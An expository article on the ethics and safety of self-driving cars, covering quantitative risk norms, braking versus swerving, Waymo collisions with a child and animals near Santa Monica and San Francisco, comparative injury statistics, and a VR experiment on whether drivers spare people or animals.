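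*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) identifies passages in German law on automated driving that require a complete absence of risk. Read literally, they would prohibit self-driving cars, because no car is free of risk. Other passages compare the danger from a self-driving car with the danger typical of local traffic, a standard that manufacturers can meet.

### An acceptable risk in numbers

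Johansson later co-wrote *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020), which helped to turn the idea into a numerical standard by proposing a maximum frequency for each class of harm. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for pedestrians, using Swedish injury data to set a minimum average time between impacts at each speed. It assumes that, on urban roads where the car drives at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears on the road once every 1,000 hours. Dividing these 1,000 hours by the minimum time between impacts gives the share of those pedestrians the car may hit.

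The last column of the table applies the same limits to a billion self-driving cars, roughly the number of cars in the world, each driving an hour a day.

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts | Pedestrians the car may hit, urban road at 50 km/h | Impacts per day, a billion cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
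| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

If simulations show that a car would exceed any of these limits at a given speed, it must drive more slowly on that type of road. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) generalises the method by setting limits on a car's decisions according to its capabilities and the conditions outside.

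Where people are rare, this approach is less strict than the stopping-within-sight rule. For a highway at 100 km/h, Krook and colleagues assume that a pedestrian appears once every 10 million hours. The car could hit one in 100 of those pedestrians at more than 40 km/h and still meet the approach's limit. The stopping-within-sight rule would require the car to be able to stop for anyone standing in its lane, however rarely that happened.

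### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Sütfeld and colleagues consider Johansson and Nilsson's proposal unrealistic in cities and in traffic that includes human drivers. They object that a car prepared for every unlikely event would be so cautious that many owners would switch the system off and other drivers would overtake it dangerously. In the simulations of parked vehicles described earlier, even moderate assumptions about hidden pedestrians slowed the car almost to a halt, which supports their claim that such a car would be very cautious.

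However, Sütfeld and colleagues attribute to Johansson and Nilsson the claim that the car will always handle any unexpected event safely. A car that only has to keep the risk acceptably low can ignore the least likely events and drive faster. The objection then depends on where the limit on risk is set, since a strict limit would still make the car drive slowly and a loose one would still leave it with some of the dilemmas.

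A careful car can't prevent a distracted human driver from swerving into its lane. Slowing down gives both vehicles more time to react and reduces the force of the impact, but the car doesn't control the other driver's speed. Technical faults would cause some crashes even if every car were automated.

Finally, a situation that is very unlikely for one car becomes likely across a fleet. Sütfeld and colleagues expect critical situations somewhere in the world every day, and the table above gives a similar rate of one pedestrian a day hit at more than 40 km/h, even if every car meets the limit. Most of these impacts would involve no choice between victims, because the car could do nothing better than brake. But if only one in 1,000 of the impacts above 20 km/h did involve a choice, cars would face about 40 such choices a year. Manufacturers would have decided the outcomes in advance, even if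 the software only had a rule to stay in the lane.

### Braking in a straight line

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that a car too close to stop still faces no real dilemma, because braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. The argument applies to a car in good repair that will hit something whether it swerves or not, as long as nothing it could hit is another road vehicle.

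The main reason is tyre grip. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road does not slide, so it grips through static friction. If braking and steering together require more force than static friction can supply, the tyre begins to slide and grips less. Davnall compares the maximum force to a budget that braking and steering share. Because the two forces act at right angles, a simple version of the limit is:

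a_brake² + a_steer² ≤ a_max²

Here a_brake is the deceleration from braking, a_steer is the sideways acceleration from steering, and a_max is the largest acceleration the tyres can provide in any direction. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person appears 15 m ahead. The car reacts in 0.5 s, and a_max is 7 m/s². The table shows the car's position when it reaches the person, ignoring the time the steering needs to take effect.

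| How the car uses its grip | Movement sideways | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | none | 32 km/h |
| Steering at half of a_max, braking with the rest | 0.7 m | 35 km/h |
| Steering only | 1.2 m | 50 km/h |

A car 1.8 m wide has to move about 1.2 m sideways to miss a person in the middle of its path. It can barely do so, and only if it does not brake. It would then be heading at 50 km/h toward whatever was beside the lane. An adult hit at that speed has about a 10% chance of dying, compared with 1% at 32 km/h.

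A swerving car may also skid, spin and hit something sideways, which is worse for the people inside. Davnall cites a British study in which a driver's risk of death at 30 mph was 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side. Pedestrians may react by jumping back onto the pavement the car is swerving towards.

These risks would be justified only if the car could determine that it was avoiding a much worse collision. Its sensors can't reliably detect how old or frail people are, or count people standing behind one another. It could get personal details only by constantly collecting data about everyone nearby, which would seriously invade their privacy.

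Emergency braking in a bend may carry the car out of its lane. Davnall answers that cars should already be taking sharp bends slowly, and recommends Johansson and Nilsson's approach of reducing speed further where the lane is narrow.

The argument is convincing when every path ends in a collision, but "always" is too strong for emergencies in general. If a child has taken only one step into the car's path, moving 0.7 m might be enough to miss the child, though braking would then slow the car by 3 km/h less. Davnall would still hesitate, because the car might misjudge the grip or hit a hidden bump on the verge. These are good reasons not to leave the road, but weaker reasons not to move over within a wide, empty lane.

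Davnall also accepts that the argument does not settle cases with several vehicles. If a lorry is coming head-on, stopping does little to reduce the force of the collision. It may be safer to mount a low kerb and then brake, but that depends on the lorry's path, the width of the road and whether anyone is on the pavement.

### Keeping danger away from people who were safe

Lawlor also argues against swerving, but on the basis of responsibility rather than physics. On this view, a car should brake and stay in its lane unless it can swerve without putting other people at risk. Lawlor argues that even readers who would divert the trolley to save five people should accept this rule.

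In one of his examples, a woman runs across the road and clears an approaching car's lane. Five friends follow her too late and are still in the lane, and another person waits on the pavement. The car can brake but still hit the five, or swerve and hit either the woman or the person on the pavement. If only the number of deaths mattered, hitting the woman would be as bad as hitting the person on the pavement, and either would be better than hitting the five.

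Most people would reject driving onto the pavement, and Lawlor explains this with the idea of a safe space. People are in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. This covers the person on the pavement, the woman who got across in time, and the passengers of a self-driving car that is obeying the law.

Lawlor bases the rule on responsibility, not blame. Suppose a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and a car can avoid them only by swerving into a cyclist in a cycle lane. The passenger has done nothing wrong, but the motorcyclist is responsible for not putting the passenger in danger, and the car is responsible for not swerving into the cycle lane. The car also doesn't have to work out who is at fault. Software could rarely do this, because it could not tell, for example, whether a pedestrian had stepped into the road carelessly or been blown there by the wind.

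The rule is hardest to defend when the expected number of deaths differs greatly between the options. In another of Lawlor's examples, a lorry is heading for a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger has a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian has a 1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if it stays and 0.01 if it swerves.

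Lawlor would still have the car stay in its lane. He compares swerving to a surgeon imposing a 1% risk of death on a healthy patient, without consent, to save five others. He allows an exception for negligible risks but does not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible. Ordinary driving also weakens the comparison, because it already imposes small risks on pedestrians without their consent. Many people would accept a fixed rule against driving onto the pavement, but not if it led to 180 times as many expected deaths.

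A fixed rule has the advantage of being predictable. If cars never swerve towards people on the pavement, careful pedestrians can keep themselves safe whatever others do, whereas a car that swerves to save the larger number can endanger a bystander when a group runs into the road. Lawlor suggests that his rule might prevent more deaths overall by giving people a stronger reason to be careful, but he offers no data for this and does not rely on it.

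### Whether dilemmas still matter

Researchers still disagree about how often cars will have to choose whom to hit. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that any car will ever have to solve a trolley problem, while *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) treats every imminent collision at a junction as a form of trolley problem. The second view is too broad, because a car that can only brake can't choose whom to hit.

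According to Nyholm, Johannes Himmelreich objects that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also have too little time to make a meaningful choice. But software can compare several manoeuvres within milliseconds. The car is more likely to lack reliable information about what each one would do than to lack time.

Nyholm also describes a reply from Geoff Keeling, who compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it helps physicists understand real gases, and an unrealistic crash can likewise help people work out what they value. Nyholm thinks comparing crashes with trolley cases is useful even where the comparison fails, because the differences show what matters on real roads. Unlike a bystander at the switch, who knows what will happen and can ignore blame, a car's designers have to deal with uncertain outcomes and legal responsibility.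 Nyholm therefore recommends using trolley cases alongside other methods, such as legal reasoning.

People's instincts about such cases may also be unreliable. In one experiment that Sütfeld and colleagues describe, up to 70% of participants pushed the man off the footbridge in virtual reality, compared with about 10% who approved of it in writing. If the way researchers present a dilemma can change the answers that much, reactions to individual crashes are a poor basis for programming a car. Designers would do better to start from general principles, such as that fewer deaths are better or that people in cars should not shift danger onto pedestrians. These principles can still conflict, as in Lawlor's lorry example.

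Other critics would rather discuss ordinary driving than trolley cases. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* that trolley cases rarely apply to real cars, which more often have to balance safety, efficiency and traffic rules. Himmelreich's examples include a car approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez regard such trade-offs as political, because a community has to decide together what the software should aim for.

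Slowing down replaces many choices about whom to hit with an earlier choice about speed. This is an improvement because designers can use data and public debate to choose the speed, and the car does not have to identify anyone. But the chosen speed still determines how much danger pedestrians face so that passengers can save time.

### How the same speed protects animals

A car that can stop for a child can usually stop for a dog in the same place, because stopping distance does not depend on what is in the road. If the software brakes for any solid obstacle, a designer who cared only about children would also protect the dog without doing anything more.

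Driving slowly gives less protection to animals that are smaller or faster than a child. A cat may be harder to detect than a child at the same distance, which leaves the car less room to stop. An animal's speed matters more when something blocks the car's view. In the earlier example, a car passing 2 m from a parked van at about 11 km/h could avoid hitting a child who ran out at 2.8 m/s. A dog running at 8 m/s would cross the same gap in a quarter of a second, before the car began to brake. The car might hit the dog, but at no more than 11 km/h.

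How designers set the speed also matters. Under the stopping-within-sight rule, a car has to be able to stop for a deer standing in its lane, even where no one expects pedestrians. Under limits like those of Krook and colleagues, which count only collisions with pedestrians, a car may drive fast wherever pedestrians are rare. Many roads with few pedestrians run through forests and farmland, where large animals are common. Designers could add a limit for collisions with animals, but they would first have to decide how many such collisions are acceptable.

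### Cases that slowing down does not settle

A car that obeys the stopping-within-sight rule can still hit a deer that leaps out from the side of the road. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road with a clear view of 100 m. It can stop in about 46 m, so it is following the rule. If a deer jumps out 20 m ahead, the car hits it at about 69 km/h.

The car could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at less than 49 km/h. If the deer started only 5 m from the car's path and ran at 10 m/s, it would arrive within the car's reaction time, and no steady speed could guarantee that the car would stop in time. Slowing to 49 km/h past every forest would add about 38 minutes to a fully wooded journey that takes an hour at 80 km/h, so few passengers would accept it.

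Swerving is seldom a good response to the deer either. At higher speeds, changing direction takes more of the tyres' grip, and the car may end up in a ditch or in front of oncoming traffic. Lawlor's rule would also forbid swerving around an animal if that put another person at risk. It would allow the car to swerve towards an animal to spare a person, because the rule protects only people from the danger that swerving creates.

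Braking can endanger someone behind. The World Economic Forum (2016) recounts Patrick Lin's example of a car that can't brake because a large lorry has been tailgating it for a mile, so it has to swerve into one of two other vehicles. Johansson and Nilsson's approach suggests that the car could have used that mile to change lanes or to leave a larger gap in front so that it would never need to brake hard.

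That does not help if the vehicle behind has only just arrived. Davnall gives the example of a loose tarpaulin that blows in front of a car with a lorry close behind. Gentle braking would be best, because hitting the tarpaulin does little harm. But Davnall warns against letting cars judge which objects are worth hitting, since a mistake could kill someone. Lawlor would let the car brake hard, because drivers have a duty to leave enough room behind the vehicle in front.

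When a dog is in front of the car and a motorcyclist is close behind, braking hard may be lawful but still injure the motorcyclist, while braking gently may kill the dog. Sütfeld and colleagues similarly ask how a car should choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person.

A lower speed also makes this conflict less likely. If a dog appears 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the car has to brake at about 6.5 m/s² to stop in time. A motorcyclist behind the car who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² then needs a gap of about 16 m to avoid hitting the car. At 30 km/h, the car can stop for the dog by braking at only 3.2 m/s², and the motorcyclist needs a gap of about 7 m.

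## What has happened when a person or an animal appeared in front of a driverless car?

Driverless cars have hit children, dogs and at least one cat. In the best-documented case, a car going slightly slower would probably have stopped before it reached the child. Speed mattered little in some other cases, because a dog ran at the car too fast or a cat was already underneath it. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Nobody knows whether they also hit fewer animals, because human drivers rarely report such collisions.

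### The child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

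The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph. It braked but still hit her with the right side of its front end. She had come from the car's left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so both figures come from Waymo alone.

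The human driver in the comparison presumably also starts at 17 mph. If so, the comparison measures how quickly the car reacted and how well it braked, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside that queue.

The stopping formula gives a rough answer to the second question. Suppose the car reacted in 0.5 s, braked at 7 m/s² and hit the girl at 6 mph. It would have covered 3.8 m before braking and 3.6 m while slowing down, so she would have come into view about 7.4 m ahead. A driver with the same brakes who took about 0.8 s to react would have hit her at 14 mph. The table shows how fast the car would have hit her from other approach speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

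| Approach speed | 0.5 s reaction | 0.8 s reaction | 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | none | 9 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | none | none | 12 mph |

Waymo's car did much better than it would have at the speed limit, where it would have hit the girl at 22 mph even with a quick reaction. It also did better than a driver with the average reaction time of 1.5 s, who would have hit her before the brakes acted. But at 15 mph the same car would have stopped about 0.8 m short of her.

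That last result does not depend on the assumed reaction time or braking rate, as long as both are the same at the two speeds. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes more energy than the car has at 15 mph, since 17² − 6² is 253 and 15² is 225. The slower car also travels less distance before it begins to brake. And it would have been farther back when the girl ran out, so she might have crossed safely in front of it.

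A stricter school zone, with a limit of 15 mph, ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. By the estimate above, the car left that zone less than a second before the girl came into view. It could have accelerated gently from 15 mph to 17 mph in that distance, so the figures don't show whether it broke the 15 mph limit.

#### The federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

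The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reported that the board had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the board's preliminary account describes what happened without making that finding or assigning fault. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that critics had called for Waymo to suspend its service. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* noted that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

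The evidence suggests that the car should have approached more slowly. It had just left a school at the busiest time of the morning, and a line of stopped vehicles hid one side of the road. Driving 100 m at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes less than two seconds longer, and the car was carrying no passengers. In Germany, the stricter duty towards children would have applied.

Choosing 15 mph involves some hindsight, however. If the girl had appeared 5 m ahead, the car would have had to be going about 12 mph to stop in time, and if she had stepped out even closer, it would have had to be moving very slowly. The occlusion-aware speed caps described earlier set the speed before anyone knows where a child will appear.

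In a separate case involving Waymo and children's safety, NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 into 2,895 of the company's vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall has fixed a problem. American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus while children are getting on or off. Drivers must in effect assume the worst case, that the bus hides a child, and may not pass it at any speed. Engineers therefore don't have to estimate how likely a child is to appear, and a car that passes the bus breaks the law even if nobody runs out.

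### The reference driver model and a dog in San Francisco

The simulated human in Waymo's account of Santa Monica is a reference driver model, which represents an attentive driver. Waymo calls its version NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). The company had used it three years earlier in a case involving a dog.

On the morning of 21 May 2023, a Waymo killed a small dog on Toland Street in San Francisco. The car was driving in autonomous mode at 23 mph (37 km/h), with a test driver in the driving seat, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report Waymo filed with the federal regulator. Neither the software nor the test driver braked. A Waymo spokesperson attributed this to the dog's "unusual path" and said it had run at high speed straight towards the side of the car, Business Today (2023) reported.

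Waymo reconstructed the event in simulation, with the model driver in control, to judge whether anyone could have avoided the dog. The model driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and it starts trying to avoid a collision after the delay expected of an alert person. It could not avoid the dog in the simulation, so Waymo called the collision unavoidable.

The model is a demanding standard in one respect, because real drivers are often distracted. The 0.8 s estimated above for Santa Monica is about half the average reaction time. A car that matches the model should therefore respond better than most people.

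But "unavoidable" here means that an attentive human could not have avoided the collision from that position and at that speed. A car that reacts in 0.5 s needs about 13 m to stop from 23 mph, but less than 7 m from 15 mph. A model driver that approached more slowly might therefore have avoided a dog that it would hit at 23 mph. To test the car's approach speed as well as its reaction, Waymo would have to let the model driver set its own speed based on what was visible beforehand.

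Slowing down may not have saved this dog. A dog running at 8 m/s from less than 4 m away would have reached the car before the brakes acted, whatever the car's speed. According to the spokesperson, the dog ran at the side of the car, where braking does little good. But according to the crash report, it ran into the street in front of the car, where earlier braking or a lower speed could have helped. *Self-Driving Taxi Kills Dog in San Francisco* (Hope, 2023) quotes the same wording from a report to California's motor vehicle department.

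The simulation also does not explain why the software did not brake. The software may not have detected the dog in time, or it may have wrongly predicted that the dog would stop or turn away. Even when a collision is certain, braking can make it less severe, as it did in Santa Monica. The test driver's failure to brake is some evidence that a person could not have responded either, though people supervising a self-driving car may be less alert than drivers.

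### The cat under the car

In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco's Mission District killed a cat called KitKat, who lived at a corner shop and was well known in the neighbourhood. The car had stopped to pick up passengers. Waymo at first said the cat had darted underneath as the car pulled away.

In December, The New York Times published surveillance footage that showed more of what had happened. According to the Daily Mail's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a bystander crouched near the front of the car, trying to coax KitKat away from its tyre. The cat moved farther underneath, and the car then drove off and ran over KitKat.

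Stopping distance did not matter in KitKat's case, because the car was standing still. A useful test for any of these collisions is to ask what would have happened at half the speed. The car in Santa Monica would have stopped, but the outcome for KitKat would almost certainly have been the same, since a car pulling away is already slow and its wheels need to turn only once to run over a cat. To avoid that, the car had to detect the cat and wait.

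Sensors on a car's roof and corners have little or no view of the ground beneath it. A human driver can't see under a car either, but might hear someone shout, or notice a person crouching by the front wheel and get out to look. Software could record that a small animal had gone towards the car and not come out, and treat the space underneath as occupied. It could also treat a person crouching beside the car as a reason not to move, even without identifying what the person was doing.

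Either precaution would cause little delay, because it would hold up a passenger only when an animal or a person was that close. It would also protect people, since a small child could crawl after a ball in the same place, and the bystander in this case was close to the car shortly before it moved. Waymo's stated policy on animals has little to do with the outcome, because ranking people and animals can't help a cat that the car does not take into account.

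### The dog in the Western Addition

A few weeks later, at about 8 p.m. on 30 November 2025, a Waymo hit a small unleashed dog near the corner of Scott and Eddy streets, also in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed that its car had made contact with the dog in the road. The Daily Mail reported that the dog had severe injuries to its pelvis and that its family later had it put down.

It was dark by then, so visibility may have mattered. Whether a lower speed would have saved this dog depends on how fast the car was going and how far away the dog was when the car first detected it. If the car detected the dog from 15 m and was going faster than about 40 km/h, it was driving too fast to stop. If it detected the dog only at 3 m, it could have stopped only from about 14 km/h or less, so the main failure was in perception. If the dog ran into the road too late for any response, neither better sensors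 nor moderately slower driving would have helped much.

### How often Waymo's cars injure people

A few collisions are weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the injuries in crashes involving its cars over that distance with the injuries expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. The numbers in the first two rows are rounded.

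| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries per mile than human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. That is about one crash that injures a pedestrian every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million miles for human drivers. Waymo counted every crash that involved one of its moving cars, regardless of who was at fault.

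The company calculated these figures itself, but an independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer of them per mile. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the researchers had limited mileage data there.

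*Rise of the machines* also bears on the worry that cautious cars cause rear-end collisions. According to its abstract, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human drivers' cars, and Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Rear-end collisions still make up about half of Waymo's crashes with injuries, according to the company's own data. So the way the cars brake has not made them more likely than other cars to be hit from behind, but it may explain why this type of crash has fallen less than most.

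One IIHS researcher explained part of the difference by saying that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, "to our knowledge, they don't speed" (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

Waymo's 82% advantage is over an average that includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. British and United Nations rules refer to a careful and competent driver, who has fewer crashes than the average, so Waymo's advantage over such a driver is probably smaller.

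Most of the evidence also comes from city streets. Waymo's benchmark leaves out motorways, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on unlit country roads, where the stopping-within-sight rule would slow a car most and where drivers encounter deer.

Low injury rates also don't show that the cars follow the stopping-within-sight rule, since quick reactions alone could keep the rates low. The Santa Monica investigation concerns the car's speed on the approach, and an average over 271 million miles can't show whether that speed was low enough.

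### Why animal collisions are hard to compare

Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals between July 2025 and July 2026, and described six of them as involving domestic animals, according to federal data cited by the Daily Mail. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026 alone, so it reported fewer than one animal crash per five million miles.

There is no good figure for human drivers, so it is hard to say whether that is rare by comparison. A driver who runs over a cat will often drive on, and may not notice. Most American data on crashes by human drivers come from police reports, which generally require a certain amount of damage, and a cat or a small dog may leave no mark on a car. By contrast, the companies that run driverless cars must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, an injury or property damage.

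For crashes that injure people, Waymo can correct for this difference. NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. A similar correction for animals would need an estimate of the share of collisions that drivers leave unreported, and that share could be so large that a small error in it would greatly change the result. For example, the true number of cats hit is 50 times the reported number if drivers report 2% of them, and 100 times if they report 1%.

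Waymo's own count is probably incomplete too. A pet is legally property in most places, so its death is likely to lead to a report, particularly when an owner complains. A pigeon, a rat or a squirrel has no owner, and the car may not detect that it hit one. The count of nine is therefore best read as a minimum, weighted towards animals whose absence somebody noticed.

Where and when a car drives also matters. A taxi working in San Francisco at night will meet more cats than a car commuting on a motorway by day. The fairest baseline would come from human-driven taxis on the same streets at the same hours, with cameras recording every contact.

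### The "pet destroyers" dispute

Tesla runs a smaller robotaxi service that relies on cameras, without lidar or radar. On 3 October 2026, the company moved the service's closing time in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main obstacle to driving later was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that the service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

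About a week later, in a livestreamed interview with a club of Tesla owners, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and said that they "run over a lot of pets", though he conceded that the company might have improved. He also said that Tesla had solved its own problem and would release an update. Price (2026) reported the remarks on 12 October in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*. The Daily Mail noted that Musk gave no date for the update and no data on how well it works.

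The federal data support part of what he said, because Waymo's cars do hit pets. But the data don't show that Waymo hits more pets per mile than Tesla or human drivers do. Tesla reported one animal collision, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor on board, while Waymo reported at least nine in the same period. But Tesla's fleet is much smaller and operates mostly in one city. It also stops running at 11 p.m., so it avoids some of the hours when small animals are hardest to see.

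Lambert argues that lidar would solve Musk's problem, and the physics partly supports this. A camera needs light from elsewhere and contrast with the background, and there is little of either when a grey kitten is on a dark road. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance, so the kitten's colour matters much less, but its small size still makes it hard to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart, they are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, and only one or two would hit a kitten 15 cm tall. At 14 m, about the stopping distance from 40 km/h, three would hit it.

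However, Waymo's cars have lidar, and one of them still ran over KitKat. Better night vision would not have helped with a cat beneath the car. To prevent that kind of accident, a car has to keep track of an animal that has gone out of view and wait for it to leave. Tesla's update, as Musk described it, addresses animals that are in view but hard to make out, so a company could fix either problem and still have the other.

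In October 2024, before this dispute began, NHTSA opened an investigation into a related weakness. It covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four crashes in which drivers were using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software in poor visibility caused by sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The software is driver assistance, so a human had to supervise it, but it relies on cameras, as the robotaxis do.

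Tesla applies the stopping-within-sight rule crudely by closing its service at 11 p.m., which keeps its cars off the road when they can't see well enough. Slowing the cars down would apply the rule more precisely. If the update extended the distance at which a camera can make out a grey kitten from 8 m to 15 m, for example, the car's speed cap on a dry road would rise from about 27 to 41 km/h. Tesla could support Musk's claim by publishing the distance at which its cars detect a small dark animal at night and how fast they drive in those conditions.

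## Whom do people spare when they must choose between a person and an animal?

Adults usually spared the person, both in a driving simulator and in an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions. Children do so much less consistently, and in one American study most of them would have saved ten dogs instead of one person. The adults' choices agree with rule 7 of the German code, which puts people before animals. But these experiments offered a choice between certain deaths, and the designers of a real car have to decide how much risk to a person is acceptable to avoid hitting an animal.

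### A choice between two lanes

Sütfeld and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany ran the simulator experiment. Their 105 participants wore virtual reality headsets that put them in the driver's seat of a car on a two-lane suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 m from the obstacles, but they could not brake. They had four seconds to decide in the slow version and one second in the fast version. The screen froze and faded to black just before impact.

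The 17 obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, people and groups. The animals included a dog, a goat, a deer and a boar. With an empty lane as a control, there were 18 options and 153 possible pairs. Long sessions in a headset can cause nausea, so each participant faced only nine pairs at each speed, and the researchers pooled everyone's choices. After excluding four participants, they had 909 choices at each speed.

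They then tried to predict which lane people would choose. Their main model gives each obstacle a single number, called its value of life, and calculates the probability that the driver takes the left lane:

p(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−X)), where X = ω_right − ω_left + sω_s + ω_b

Here ω_right and ω_left are the values of the obstacles in the right and left lanes. A driver who takes the left lane spares the obstacle on the right, so a higher ω_right makes the left lane more likely. The term s is 1 or −1 depending on the car's starting lane, ω_s measures how strongly the starting lane affects the choice, and ω_b measures any general preference for one lane. When X is zero, the driver is equally likely to take either lane. This model is a logistic regression, and fitting it means finding the ω values that best match the choices people made.

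In the slow version, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. Without the lane terms, X is 0.64 when the boy is on the right and the man on the left, and the model predicts that 65.5% of drivers will spare the boy.

In this model, the value of a life measures how consistently people spare it, not how much it is worth. Only the differences between values matter, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. If everyone thought a person was slightly more important than a dog, they would all spare the person every time, and the model would place the two values very far apart. The gap would be just as large if everyone thought a person was worth a million dogs.

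Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one and a more detailed one, testing each on choices they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct predictions, 4 s | Correct predictions, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

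The most detailed model did worst because it had only about six choices for each pair, so it fitted chance variation as if it were preference. In the slow version, for example, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. The simplest model used five categories: an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. It predicted choices almost as well as the model with a value for every obstacle. The dog ranked highest among the animals, and children ranked above adults, but these distinctions barely improved the predictions.

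Many of the choices were easy, such as a person against an object or an empty lane, which makes the model's 91% accuracy less impressive. Three of the four excluded participants had gone against the model's predictions in more than half of their choices, and counting them would have lowered the accuracy by one to three percentage points. They may have misunderstood the task or disagreed with everyone else about whom to spare.

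#### The effect of having one second

The researchers used trials with one empty lane to estimate how often people pressed the wrong key. Participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one second. The gap between the highest and lowest values of life also shrank by half when they had less time. The faster choices may reflect weaker preferences or more mistakes, and the researchers can't tell which from this experiment.

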